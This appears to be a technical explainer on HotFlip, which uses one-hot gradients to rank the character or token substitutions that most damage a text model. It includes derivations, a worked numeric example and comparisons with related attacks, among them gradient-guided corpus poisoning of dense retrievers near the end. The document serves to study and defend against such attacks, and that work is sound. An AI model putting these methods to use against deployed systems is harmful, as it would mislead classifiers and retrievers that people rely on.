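# HotFlip: using one-hot gradients to find the most damaging character or token change, for attack and for training

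## Text as input to a neural network, and attacks on it before HotFlip

HotFlip is a method for finding the one-letter or one-word change to a text that most damages a neural network's output. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presented it as an attack on text classifiers and as a source of examples for training more robust ones. In one example, a classifier labels a news story about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township as World, with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of the word "mood" to a capital P makes the same classifier label the story as Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. An input altered on purpose to make a model fail is called an adversarial example. Researchers had been making adversarial examples from images for several years before HotFlip, but text had proved harder.

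### From letters to numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so text must first be converted to numbers. This usually starts with a fixed alphabet of characters or a fixed vocabulary of words. Each character or word in the text is then represented by a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each symbol in the set, with 1 for the symbol present and 0 everywhere else. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) attacks a character-level classifier in which the letter "c" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, ..., 0). A text of 200 characters becomes a sequence of 200 such vectors.

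One-hot vectors don't show which symbols are alike, because any two of them differ in exactly two entries. Most networks therefore turn each one into an embedding, a shorter list of learned numbers that represents the symbol. They do this with a matrix multiplication, $e = Qx$, where $x$ is the one-hot vector and $Q$ holds one column per symbol. Since $x$ contains a single 1, the product is the column for that symbol. The classifier in the Soweto example uses 25 numbers per character, and word-level models commonly use a few hundred per word.

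The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. For a classifier it is usually $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class $y$. With World at 57%, the loss on the Soweto story is about 0.56. After the flip, World has at most 5%, so the loss is at least about 3.0. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss and does not care which wrong class the model predicts.

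The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the computation changes. Training takes the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the derivatives with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes all of them in a single backward pass. With one-hot input, every entry has a derivative, including the entries that are 0, because multiplying by $Q$ works for any numbers. The loss therefore has a rate of change in the "P" entry even where the text has a "d". HotFlip is based on this full set of derivatives, called the one-hot gradient.

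Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or must build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses stricter definitions, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data and a "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge. By that standard HotFlip needs less than full white-box access, because the attack does not use the training data. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

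### Why the image attack does not carry over

For images, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes one gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

In their best-known demonstration, a classifier stops recognising a photograph of a panda after a change too small for people to see. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. If a unit in the network multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$, the small changes to the inputs add up and shift the unit's value by $\epsilon m n$. With a thousand inputs and weights around 0.1, changing each input by 0.007 shifts the value by 0.7.

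Text cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way an image can. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, point out that any value from 0 to 255 is a valid pixel, whereas an arbitrary vector rarely corresponds to a word. The same problem arises with characters: a network can compute with a vector that has 0.993 in the entry for "d" and 0.007 in the entry for "P", but that vector does not represent any character. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings instead. Because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, they presented the technique as a way to make a classifier generalise better and stated that they no longer intended it as a defence against an adversary.

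Liang and colleagues applied the method for attacking image classifiers directly to text. The classifier had correctly labelled their input, a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, as Means of Transportation. The fast gradient sign method changed the label to Company, but it also inserted stray letters between nearly all the words and made the passage unreadable. Altering only the characters with the largest gradients produced misspellings that any reader would notice.

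Changes to text are also hard to hide. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) observes that a reader who overlooks a changed pixel will often see a changed letter, and that a spelling checker may catch it. The survey adds that changing a word can alter what a sentence means, in which case a different output is not an error. In 2025, NIST still named discrete input and the need to respect meaning as the main challenges for attacks on text.

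An attacker on text can therefore only change whole symbols. A flip replaces one symbol with another at one position, which changes one entry of a one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The attacker also has a budget, the largest number or share of symbols that may change. The budget has to be small for the text to stay legible, so the attacker has to choose flips carefully. A text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single flips, and finding the best one by trial means running the model 13,800 times.

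### A network that accepts any spelling

HotFlip's first target was a classifier based on the design in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015). The HotFlip paper calls this design CharCNN-LSTM. It processes text from letters to words to sentences, and Kim and colleagues built it to predict the next word. Liang and colleagues had already fooled a character-level model with a different structure.

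For each word, the network looks up the embeddings of its characters and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$. A set of filters then slides along the word. A filter $H$ of width $w$ covers $w$ neighbouring characters at a time, and at each position $i$ it produces one number,

$$f[i] = \tanh(\langle C[i : i+w-1], H \rangle + b),$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training tunes each filter to respond to particular runs of letters. The network keeps only the filter's largest response anywhere in the word, $\max_i f[i]$. A thousand filters thus yield a thousand numbers, however long the word is.

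These numbers pass through one or two highway layers. A highway layer computes a transformed version of its input and mixes it with the original, using a learned gate that sets the proportion separately for each entry. The highway layers help the vectors reflect meaning as well as spelling. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the words with vectors closest to that of "you" are "your", "young", "four" and "youth" before these layers, all similar in spelling, but the closest afterwards is "we". The resulting word vectors go in order into an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one word to the next. Ebrahimi and colleagues put a single classification layer after the last LSTM state, and used 1,000 filters of width 6 and two LSTM layers of 500 units each.

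A word-level model looks words up in a fixed list. Misspellings are not on the list, so they all get the same entry for unknown words. The character-level network has no such list for its input and computes a vector for any string. Kim and colleagues fed it "looooook", which their word-level model could not represent, and its nearest neighbours were "look", "looks", "looked" and "looking".

That tolerance is useful for noisy text, but it also gives an attacker many options, because each misspelling affects the rest of the network differently. A flipped letter in the middle of a long word falls inside six windows of each width-6 filter. The filter's output can change sharply if one of those windows holds its largest response before or after the flip; otherwise, the output stays the same.

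### Typos without gradients

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, attacked translation systems by damaging the input text, without using gradients. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, give an example of the harm a translation error can do. Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken the word for another that differs from it by one character.

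Belinkov and Bisk used four kinds of artificial noise. "Swap" exchanges two adjacent letters inside a word, "Mid" scrambles everything between the first and last letters, "Rand" scrambles the whole word, and "Key" replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected human errors from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing, and substituted one for each word that had a recorded error. The table gives results for three German-to-English systems that were trained only on clean text, measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. charCNN uses the character filters of Kim and colleagues, char2char works on characters throughout, and Nematus works on subword tokens, which are units between a character and a word.

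| System | Clean | Swap | Key | Rand | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

One keyboard typo in each word ruins the output of all three translation systems, though a native German speaker translated a scrambled passage without trouble. Human spelling errors lowered Google Translate's BLEU score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and Google's own spelling checker raised it only to 25.0.

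Key noise randomly alters every word in the sentence, so the collapse in scores shows how a system copes with heavy, untargeted noise. It doesn't show how few changes an attacker would need if each were well chosen, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set out to measure. Training on random typos also doesn't reliably prepare a model for other errors. When Belinkov and Bisk trained the German charCNN system on Key noise, it scored 33.28 on Key but 13.88 on human errors, which was no better than before. A mixture of noise types helped more in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), where it recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to human errors.

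### Gradients without a score for every substitution

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already used gradients to attack a text model with white-box access in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). The model was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by an embedding of 128 numbers. They computed the model's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, using the embeddings as the inputs. For any word in the review, the signs of these derivatives show which way to move each of the 128 numbers to weaken the current prediction.

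The attacker cannot set a word's 128 embedding numbers freely, since only dictionary words have embeddings. So the algorithm picks a word in the review and searches the dictionary for the replacement whose embedding differs from the current one in the directions that favor misclassification, on as many of the 128 numbers as possible. It repeats this with other words until the model's classification changes. Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews averaging 71.06 words, made the model misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. It had classified all of these correctly before the attack, but its accuracy on reviews it had not trained on was only 78.21%, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack result for those. The algorithm does not take grammar into account. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in a complaint that began "I wouldn't rent this one" made the model classify it as positive.

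Matching signs ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so it can favor a replacement that raises the current class's score. Suppose, as an invented example, that embeddings have three numbers and the derivatives of that score are +2, −0.1 and +0.1. To lower the score, the first number should fall, the second rise and the third fall. Candidate A moves each number by one unit, with the second and third moving in the right direction and the first in the wrong one. Candidate B also moves each number by one unit, but only the first moves in the right direction. The sign rule prefers A, two matches to one. Yet multiplying each move by its derivative and adding the results predicts that A will raise the score by 1.8 and B will lower it by 1.8. The algorithm also has no rule for choosing which word in the sequence to replace.

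Liang and colleagues used gradients to choose where to change a text. They marked the 50 characters with the largest derivatives in each training text, treated any word with three or more of them as important, and then inserted, misspelled or removed material around such words. The new material came from lists of common misspellings, facts they looked up online, or facts they made up. Each example took about 15 minutes and some human effort to craft. When 23 students read the altered texts, they classified them as accurately as the originals and located only 12 of 594 changes.

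One of those misspellings, "flim" for "film", made the classifier label a text about a film as one about a company, with 99.0% confidence. Liang and colleagues looked up the derivatives of the four one-hot entries that this typo switches on or off, and the signs of all four favoured the misclassification. They had taken the typo from a list, and they did not search the derivatives for the other letters of the alphabet, which were also available.

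Samanta and Mehta automated more of the process. They ranked the words of a review by a gradient-based estimate of how much each contributed to the classification, then worked down the ranking. For each word they collected a small pool of candidates: synonyms, typos that happen to be real words ("god" for "good"), and keywords typical of the film's genre. They used the gradient to help choose from this pool and did not consider words outside it.

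A 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary allow about 710,000 single substitutions. Once Papernot and colleagues had chosen a position, they could compare the 10,000 words there, but only by sign. Liang and colleagues, like Samanta and Mehta, could rank positions but chose the replacement from a short list. The field lacked an estimate of the change in loss for all 710,000 substitutions on a single scale, which would let an attacker choose the position and the new word together.

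## How one gradient computation scores every possible flip

HotFlip estimates how much every possible single-symbol substitution in a text would change the loss, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus and is the same for letters, words and subword tokens.

### A flip as a direction

The one-hot vectors of a text can be joined end to end into a single vector $x$. For a text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 symbols, $x$ has 14,000 entries, of which 200 are 1 and the rest are 0. If an attacker replaces the symbol $a$ at position $i$ with $b$, the change to $x$ is a vector $v$ with −1 in the entry for $a$ at position $i$, +1 in the entry for $b$ at the same position, and 0 everywhere else. The altered text is exactly $x + v$.

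The true loss change is $J(x+v, y) - J(x, y)$, and finding it means running the model again on the new text. Ebrahimi and colleagues replace it with a first-order approximation, the product of the one-hot gradient and the flip vector:

$$J(x+v, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x,y)^\top v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for symbol $b$ at position $i$. Only two of the 14,000 entries of $v$ are nonzero, so the estimated loss change is the derivative for the new symbol minus the derivative for the old one.

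The product is a directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the input moves along $v$. The input $x + tv$ is the old text at $t = 0$ and the new text at $t = 1$. At $t = 0.3$, position $i$ holds 0.7 of an $a$ and 0.3 of a $b$. The directional derivative is the slope of the loss at $t = 0$, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same until $t = 1$. The fast gradient sign method makes the same assumption about images, but it changes each pixel only slightly, whereas a flip changes two entries by a full unit.

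To raise the loss, an attacker computes the difference for every symbol at every position and picks the flip with the largest. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output can instead measure the loss against that output and pick the flip with the most negative difference.

Subtracting the derivative for $a$ accounts for the flip removing $a$. The derivative for $b$ alone measures only the effect of adding some $b$ while $a$ stays in place. At any one position, the subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which symbol ranks first there, but it matters when the attacker compares flips at different positions. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later attack that *ADAPT* (2026) describes, selects the position at random, so it can rank the tokens for that position by their derivatives alone.

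The same gradient is also commonly used to show which words a prediction depends on, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes. For this purpose, researchers reduce all the derivatives at a position to a single number, usually a norm. That number indicates where the model is sensitive, but it loses information HotFlip needs, namely which replacement would do the damage and whether the loss would go up or down.

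### Derivatives at entries that are 0

The method needs the derivative for $b$ at position $i$, even though the text has no $b$ there. Whether this derivative exists depends on how the program looks up embeddings. Most software stores a symbol as an integer, say 17, and fetches row 17 of the embedding matrix. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out that the derivative with respect to such an index is zero almost everywhere, so it is useless to an attacker. Multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector fetches the same row, and *ADAPT* notes that this multiplication is differentiable, unlike indexing.

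Written out, the multiplication is a weighted sum of all the embeddings,

$$e_i = Q x_i = \sum_k x_i^{(k)} e_k ,$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of symbol $k$ and the weights are the one-hot entries. Raising the weight of $b$ from 0 to a small number $h$ changes the embedding at position $i$ from $e_a$ to $e_a + h e_b$. The loss shifts slightly, and the derivative is the size of that shift divided by $h$, as $h$ shrinks. An entry of 0 can have a large derivative, just as the function $3x$ has a slope of 3 at $x = 0$.

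Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) used the same fact in *Oops I Took A Gradient* to draw samples from probability distributions over discrete data, which requires repeatedly choosing which entry to change next. They noticed that the formulas for many such distributions accept any real numbers as input, even though people evaluate them only at discrete points. They estimate how a change affects the log-probability using the same difference of two derivatives.

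Ordinary training discards the gradient at the input. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a tutorial on backpropagation, mentions adversarial attacks as one of the few reasons to keep it.

### The same score from embeddings

In practice an attacker never has to build the one-hot vectors. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, a list of 25 numbers in the character model. Because $e_i = Qx_i$, the chain rule gives $\partial J / \partial x_i = Q^\top g_i$, and the entry of this vector for symbol $b$ is the dot product $e_b^\top g_i$. Substituting this into the estimate gives

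$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a)^\top g_i .$$

A flip moves the embedding from $e_a$ to $e_b$, and its score is the dot product of that movement and the gradient. A replacement scores highly if its embedding lies far from the old one in a direction that raises the loss. Papernot and colleagues had checked only whether the signs of the movement and the derivatives agreed, whereas the dot product also weights each component of the movement by the size of its derivative.

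Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, wrote the estimate in this form for attacks on translation systems. If the gradients for all positions are the columns of a matrix $G$, the single product $Q^\top G$ holds the derivative for every symbol at every position. For the character model, this multiplies a 70 × 25 matrix by a 25 × 200 matrix and yields all 14,000 entries of the one-hot gradient. Subtracting the current symbol's entry from every entry in its column gives the estimated change in loss for each flip. The open-source attack library TextAttack implements HotFlip in this way. It then excludes the padding token, sorts the scores for all positions in one list, and works down the list, skipping any candidate that is not a single word containing letters.

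Michel and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better when they replaced the gradient with its sign. This partly returns to the older approach because it ignores the size of each derivative, but it still accounts for how far each embedding value moves. It also removes most of the difference in scale between positions where the model is very sensitive and those where it is not.

Another library, AllenNLP, splits the search into two steps. It first picks the token whose gradient has the largest norm, then uses the estimate to choose a replacement. This can miss the best flip, because the largest gradient may point in a direction where no symbol's embedding lies, while a position with a smaller gradient has a replacement in the direction its gradient points.

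The shortcut also requires a table of embeddings to multiply by. A network that builds word vectors from letters has a table for letters but not for words. To flip whole words in such a network, AllenNLP runs the letter encoder over a list of words, 5,000 by default, and builds a substitute table from the results.

The product of an embedding difference and a gradient is useful outside attacks too. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. The second embedding is that of a neutral placeholder, so the product approximates the reward that would be lost without the token.

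### A worked example

Take an alphabet of three symbols with embeddings $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (-1, 1)$, and the text "ab". The model computes a score from the two embeddings,

$$z = (2, 0) \cdot e_1 + (0, 1) \cdot e_2 ,$$

and the loss is $J = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. A high score means that the model is confident in the correct class. For "ab" the score is $2 + 1 = 3$ and the loss is 0.049.

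The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, $-1/(1 + e^{3}) = -0.0474$. Multiplying it by the weights gives the gradients at the two embeddings, $g_1 = (-0.095, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, -0.047)$. The dot products with the three embeddings make up the one-hot gradient:

| Position | Entry for a | Entry for b | Entry for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (holds a) | −0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
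| 2 (holds b) | 0 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

We can check the entry for c at position 1 by hand. Adding 0.01 of a c there changes the first embedding to (0.99, 0.01) and the score to 2.98. The loss rises by 0.00096, or about 0.096 per unit, close to the 0.095 in the table.

The estimated loss change for a flip is the new symbol's entry minus the current symbol's entry in the same row. For a → c at position 1, the estimate is 0.095 − (−0.095) = 0.190. With only four possible flips, the true loss changes are also easy to find by running the model on each new text.

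| Flip | New text | New score | Estimated loss change | True loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → c, position 1 | cb | −1 | 0.190 | 1.265 |
| a → b, position 1 | bb | 1 | 0.095 | 0.265 |
| b → a, position 2 | aa | 2 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| b → c, position 2 | ac | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates rank the flips correctly, but they are too small. The estimate for b → a is 60% of the true value, and the one for a → c is only 15%. The loss curve is nearly flat at the start, where the model is confident, and steepens as the score falls. Between a and c, the slope rises from 0.190 to 2.92. The estimate uses the starting slope for the whole distance, so the further a flip lowers the score, the more the estimate understates the increase in loss.

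In this example, the estimate is guaranteed to rank the flips correctly. Each flip affects the loss only through the score $z$, which is a linear function of the embeddings, and a lower score always means a higher loss. The estimated increase in loss is 0.0474 times the drop in score, so it ranks the flips in the same order as the true increase. A real network has many nonlinear layers between the embeddings and the loss, so the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct. On a translation model, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured a moderate rank correlation of 0.61 between estimated and true changes.

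Without the subtraction, the two flips in the example would get the same score, because the derivatives for b at position 1 and a at position 2 are both 0. But a → b raises the loss more than three times as much as b → a.

The derivatives at the 0 entries also depend on how the model's formula treats values between 0 and 1, which never occur in real text. If the model squared each one-hot entry before the lookup, its output on every real text would stay the same, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. But the slope of $x^2$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, so the derivative for every absent symbol would become 0 and the derivative for the present symbol would double. Both a → b and a → c would then score 0.190, and the attacker could not tell the harmless replacement from the damaging one. HotFlip gets useful scores because the standard lookup is linear, so mixing in a little of a symbol moves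 the embedding towards that symbol's embedding. Grathwohl and colleagues discuss this choice of formula for their sampler, and conclude from their theory that the best formula is the one whose gradient changes most slowly across inputs.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

Adding or removing a letter changes more than one position because the letters after it shift. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat such an edit as a sequence of flips. Their model stores each word in a row of $n$ slots, with padding after the last letter, so the shift affects only that word.

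One of their examples inserts an exclamation mark into "past" to make "pas!t". The fourth slot changes from "t" to "!", and the fifth from padding to "t", which makes two flips. Deleting the first letter of "ships" to get "hips" takes five flips: s → h, h → i, i → p, p → s, and s → padding. The vector for the whole edit is the sum of the flip vectors, and the estimate is the sum of their scores. For inserting $b$ at slot $j$ of a word, this is

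$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j}^{(a)}} + \sum_{j'=j+1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j'}^{(b')}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j'}^{(a')}} \right),$$

where $a'$ is the symbol now in slot $j'$ and $b'$ is the one that moves into it from the left. In a deletion the symbols move in from the right. The follow-up work on translation added the swap of two neighbouring letters, which is always a chain of two flips.

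The vector for a chain of $N$ flips has $N$ entries of −1 and $N$ of +1, so its length is $\sqrt{2N}$, which is 1.41 for a single flip and 3.16 for the deletion in "ships". In the original method, Ebrahimi and colleagues divided each score by this length so that an edit would not rank highly merely because its score sums more terms.

Dividing by the vector's length is questionable because it gives a rate per unit of distance, while the attacker cares about the total change in loss, which the undivided sum estimates. The division also penalises edits near the start of a long word. Deleting the first letter of a ten-letter word takes ten flips, so its score is divided by 3.2 times as much as a single flip's, although a reader sees only one missing letter.

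In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dividing by this length, $\sqrt{2N}$, and by the sum of the absolute entries, $2N$, and reported that neither had much impact. If padding has the embedding (0, 0) in the small example, deleting the "a" from "ab" consists of a → b at position 1 and b → padding at position 2, with an estimated change of 0.095 + 0.047 = 0.142 and a true change of 0.645. The estimate ranks the deletion second, behind a → c and ahead of a → b. Dividing by $\sqrt{2N}$ gives 0.134 for a → c, 0.071 for the deletion and 0.067 for a → b, so the order stays the same.

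The bigger problem with chains may be the linear approximation, since a shift alters many slots at once. If a filter in the character model responds most strongly to a run of letters near the end of a long word, moving the whole run one slot to the left does not change that largest response. The estimate still treats every letter in the run as replaced by its neighbour, so it can predict a large change where there is none.

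Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of adversarial training because these edits take $n$ times as long to generate as flips. Much of that extra time looks avoidable, because the sum over the later slots in the insertion formula doesn't depend on which letter is inserted. A running total from the end of the word would give this sum for every slot in one pass.

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe these edits more neatly. They place a blank symbol between letters and at both ends, so "Hello" becomes a string of 11 symbols. Every edit is then a single replacement. Replacing a blank with a letter inserts that letter, and replacing a letter with a blank deletes it. Removing the remaining blanks gives the new text. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 symbols, there are 401 positions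 and 71 choices for each, which makes 28,471 combinations, including 401 that change nothing.

Their attack runs the model on the candidates and doesn't use gradients. HotFlip could not simply use the blanks, because they disappear before the text reaches the model. The model has no embedding for them, so there is no derivative, and the letters after the edit still have to shift position.

### What the estimate costs

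For a text of 200 characters, HotFlip replaces the 13,800 forward passes of an exhaustive search with one forward pass on the original text, one backward pass, and the matrix product.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient using a constant multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation of the model, however many inputs there are. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, calls this the cheap gradient principle. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the multiple is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Measuring the gradient by nudging each input in turn and rerunning the model would take $n + 1$ evaluations for $n$ inputs. That would mean 14,001 runs for the one-hot entries, more than it takes to try all the flips and get exact answers, or 5,001 runs for the 5,000 embedding numbers. Backpropagation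 does need extra memory, because the program has to store intermediate results from the forward pass.

Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* estimates that a neural network's backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as its forward pass. Roughly half of the backward pass computes derivatives for the weights, which training needs and an attacker can skip. The other half carries the gradient back towards the input. One forward and one backward pass therefore take about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, or nearer two without the weight derivatives. The exhaustive search, with its 13,800 forward passes, takes at least 4,600 times as much. Running many altered texts in parallel would make that search faster but would not reduce its arithmetic.

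The matrix product adds little computation for characters. Multiplying a 70 × 25 matrix by a 25 × 200 matrix takes 350,000 multiplications, while the network's 1,000 filters need about 30 million to process the same text. Words take more computation because the vocabulary is much larger. The translation models of Michel and colleagues had 40,000 words, and one of them used embeddings of 300 numbers, so scoring every replacement in a 20-word sentence takes 240 million multiplications. They point out that this is no more than the model's output layer already needs, since it scores the whole vocabulary for each word the model produces. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, likewise found that scoring took less computation than a forward pass for all the models they attacked. For the film reviews that Papernot and colleagues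 attacked, scoring all 710,000 substitutions would take about 91 million multiplications.

Using the gradient saves more time on longer texts. A text twice as long has twice as many flips, and in a recurrent network each forward pass also takes about twice as long, so trying every flip takes about four times as long. The gradient computation takes only about twice as long. The news articles that Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked were up to 844 characters long, which allows 58,236 single flips with the same alphabet. Their own search doesn't use gradients. To limit the number of forward passes, they first put a space at each possible place and record the loss, then try the full alphabet only at the most promising places. For 200 characters, the first step alone takes 401 forward passes.

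An attacker can choose flips more accurately by doing some extra computation. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how large language models respond to altered input, a HotFlip-style attack picks positions at random and uses the gradient estimate to shortlist 50 tokens for each. It then runs the model with each of the 50 in place and keeps the best one only if the true loss goes up. This takes 50 forward passes per position, but the estimate only has to rank a damaging token among the top 50, even if it gets the sizes of the loss changes or their exact order wrong. All of this computation is for choosing one change. An attack that makes several, whether greedily or by beam search, has to compute a new gradient after each flip for its scores to apply to the altered text.

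## How accurate the estimate is

In the three-symbol example, HotFlip's estimate ranked the flips correctly but put the largest change at only 15% of its actual size. In a real network, the ranking can be wrong too. This matters more if the attacker makes the top-ranked flip without checking it than if they run the model on a shortlist, which only needs to include one damaging flip.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

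For a smooth model, Taylor's theorem gives the error of the estimate exactly. If a flip at position $i$ replaces $a$ with $b$, the true loss change is

$$J(x+v,y) - J(x,y) = (e_b - e_a)^\top g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_b - e_a)^\top H_i \,(e_b - e_a).$$

The first term is the estimate. In the second, $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, evaluated at some point between $e_a$ and $e_b$. It measures curvature, which is how fast the slope changes.

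An attacker can shrink the second term by taking a smaller step when changing an image, but not when changing text. Halving the change to every pixel halves the first term and cuts the second to roughly a quarter.

The estimate grows in proportion to the distance between the two embeddings, but its error grows with the square of that distance, so high-scoring flips tend to have the least reliable scores. Suppose the loss changes by $s - s^2/4$ as the embedding moves a distance $s$ in some direction. A replacement at $s = 1$ has an estimate of 1 and a true effect of 0.75. A replacement at $s = 4$ ranks higher, with an estimate of 4, but has no effect. Choosing the highest of 13,800 scores makes this worse, because the top-scoring flip is likely to be one whose effect is overestimated.

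Changing several positions at once adds another error, because a flip at one position alters the slopes at the others, and adding up the separate estimates ignores this. In the three-symbol example, turning "ab" into "ba" raises the loss by 0.645, but the two flips made separately raise it by 0.265 and 0.078, a total of 0.343. Nearly half of the joint effect comes from the interaction, so adding up even exact measurements of the single flips would not have predicted the joint effect. Ordinary language has stronger cases. In "the film is good", changing either "is" to "isn't" or "good" to "bad" reverses the verdict, but making both changes roughly restores it.

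Flat regions cause a different problem. Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. At $u = -0.5$ the output and the slope are both 0. If a position affects the loss only through this unit, every candidate there gets an estimate of 0, even one that would give $u = 2$ and raise the output to 2, so the attacker has no reason to prefer that candidate. When the unit is active, the estimate can overstate the change. At $u = 0.5$ the slope is 1, so for a candidate that gives $u = -2$ the estimated change in output is −2.5, while the true change is −0.5.

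A real network has thousands of units, and some are active for any input, so the estimates are rarely all 0. But they still leave out whatever the inactive units would contribute after the flip. The character model has a similar problem because it keeps only each filter's largest response in a word, and the gradient passes only through the window that produced that response. If a flip elsewhere in the word would give the filter a new largest response, the estimate doesn't account for it.

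### The correlation in translation

In 2018 Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on a character-level German-to-English translation system, using about 1,100 test sentences from TED talks. In each sentence they simultaneously made the highest-scoring flip in every word, then compared the sum of the estimates with the true rise in the loss. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.61. The estimates also varied less from sentence to sentence than the true changes did, which they attribute to the linear approximation.

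Each data point in this comparison is a sentence with a typo in every word, so it includes errors from interactions between flips. The agreement might be better for single flips. But sentence length probably inflates the figure. A long sentence has more flips to add up and more translated words to get wrong, so both totals would tend to be larger even if the estimate were useless for choosing between flips. The comparison also covers only flips that already had the best score in their word. The 0.61 therefore measures how well the estimate separates badly damaged sentences from lightly damaged ones, whereas an attacker mostly needs it to pick the best replacement from many candidates in the same text.

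### Gradient-chosen candidates against random ones

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) directly tested the use of the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. They attacked dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The attacker writes a 30-token passage that the retriever will return for many unrelated queries. At each step, the search picks a random position in the passage, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on each, and keeps the best one if it improves the passage. The control runs the same search with a shortlist drawn at random from the vocabulary.

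The random search needed a shortlist of 900 to match what the gradient method achieved with 30. If one gradient computation takes as much compute as three forward passes, the gradient method uses the equivalent of 33 forward passes per step, compared with 900 for the random search.

Su and colleagues also compared the estimated ranking of tokens with the true one. The estimate ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. This is far better than chance, since a random guess from the 32,500-token vocabulary in their illustration would find the best token about 0.003% of the time. Still, an attacker who used only the estimate's first choice would usually miss the best replacement.

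The advantage also varies by model. The table shows the share of test queries for which a single planted passage ranked in the top 20 of 10,000 passages. Both searches used shortlists of 150 and ran for 2,000 steps. The figures are averages over four runs on a dataset of Google search questions.

| Retriever | Gradient shortlist | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.4% | 32.5% |
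| ANCE | 65.7% | 31.0% |
| DPR-mul | 5.4% | 3.7% |
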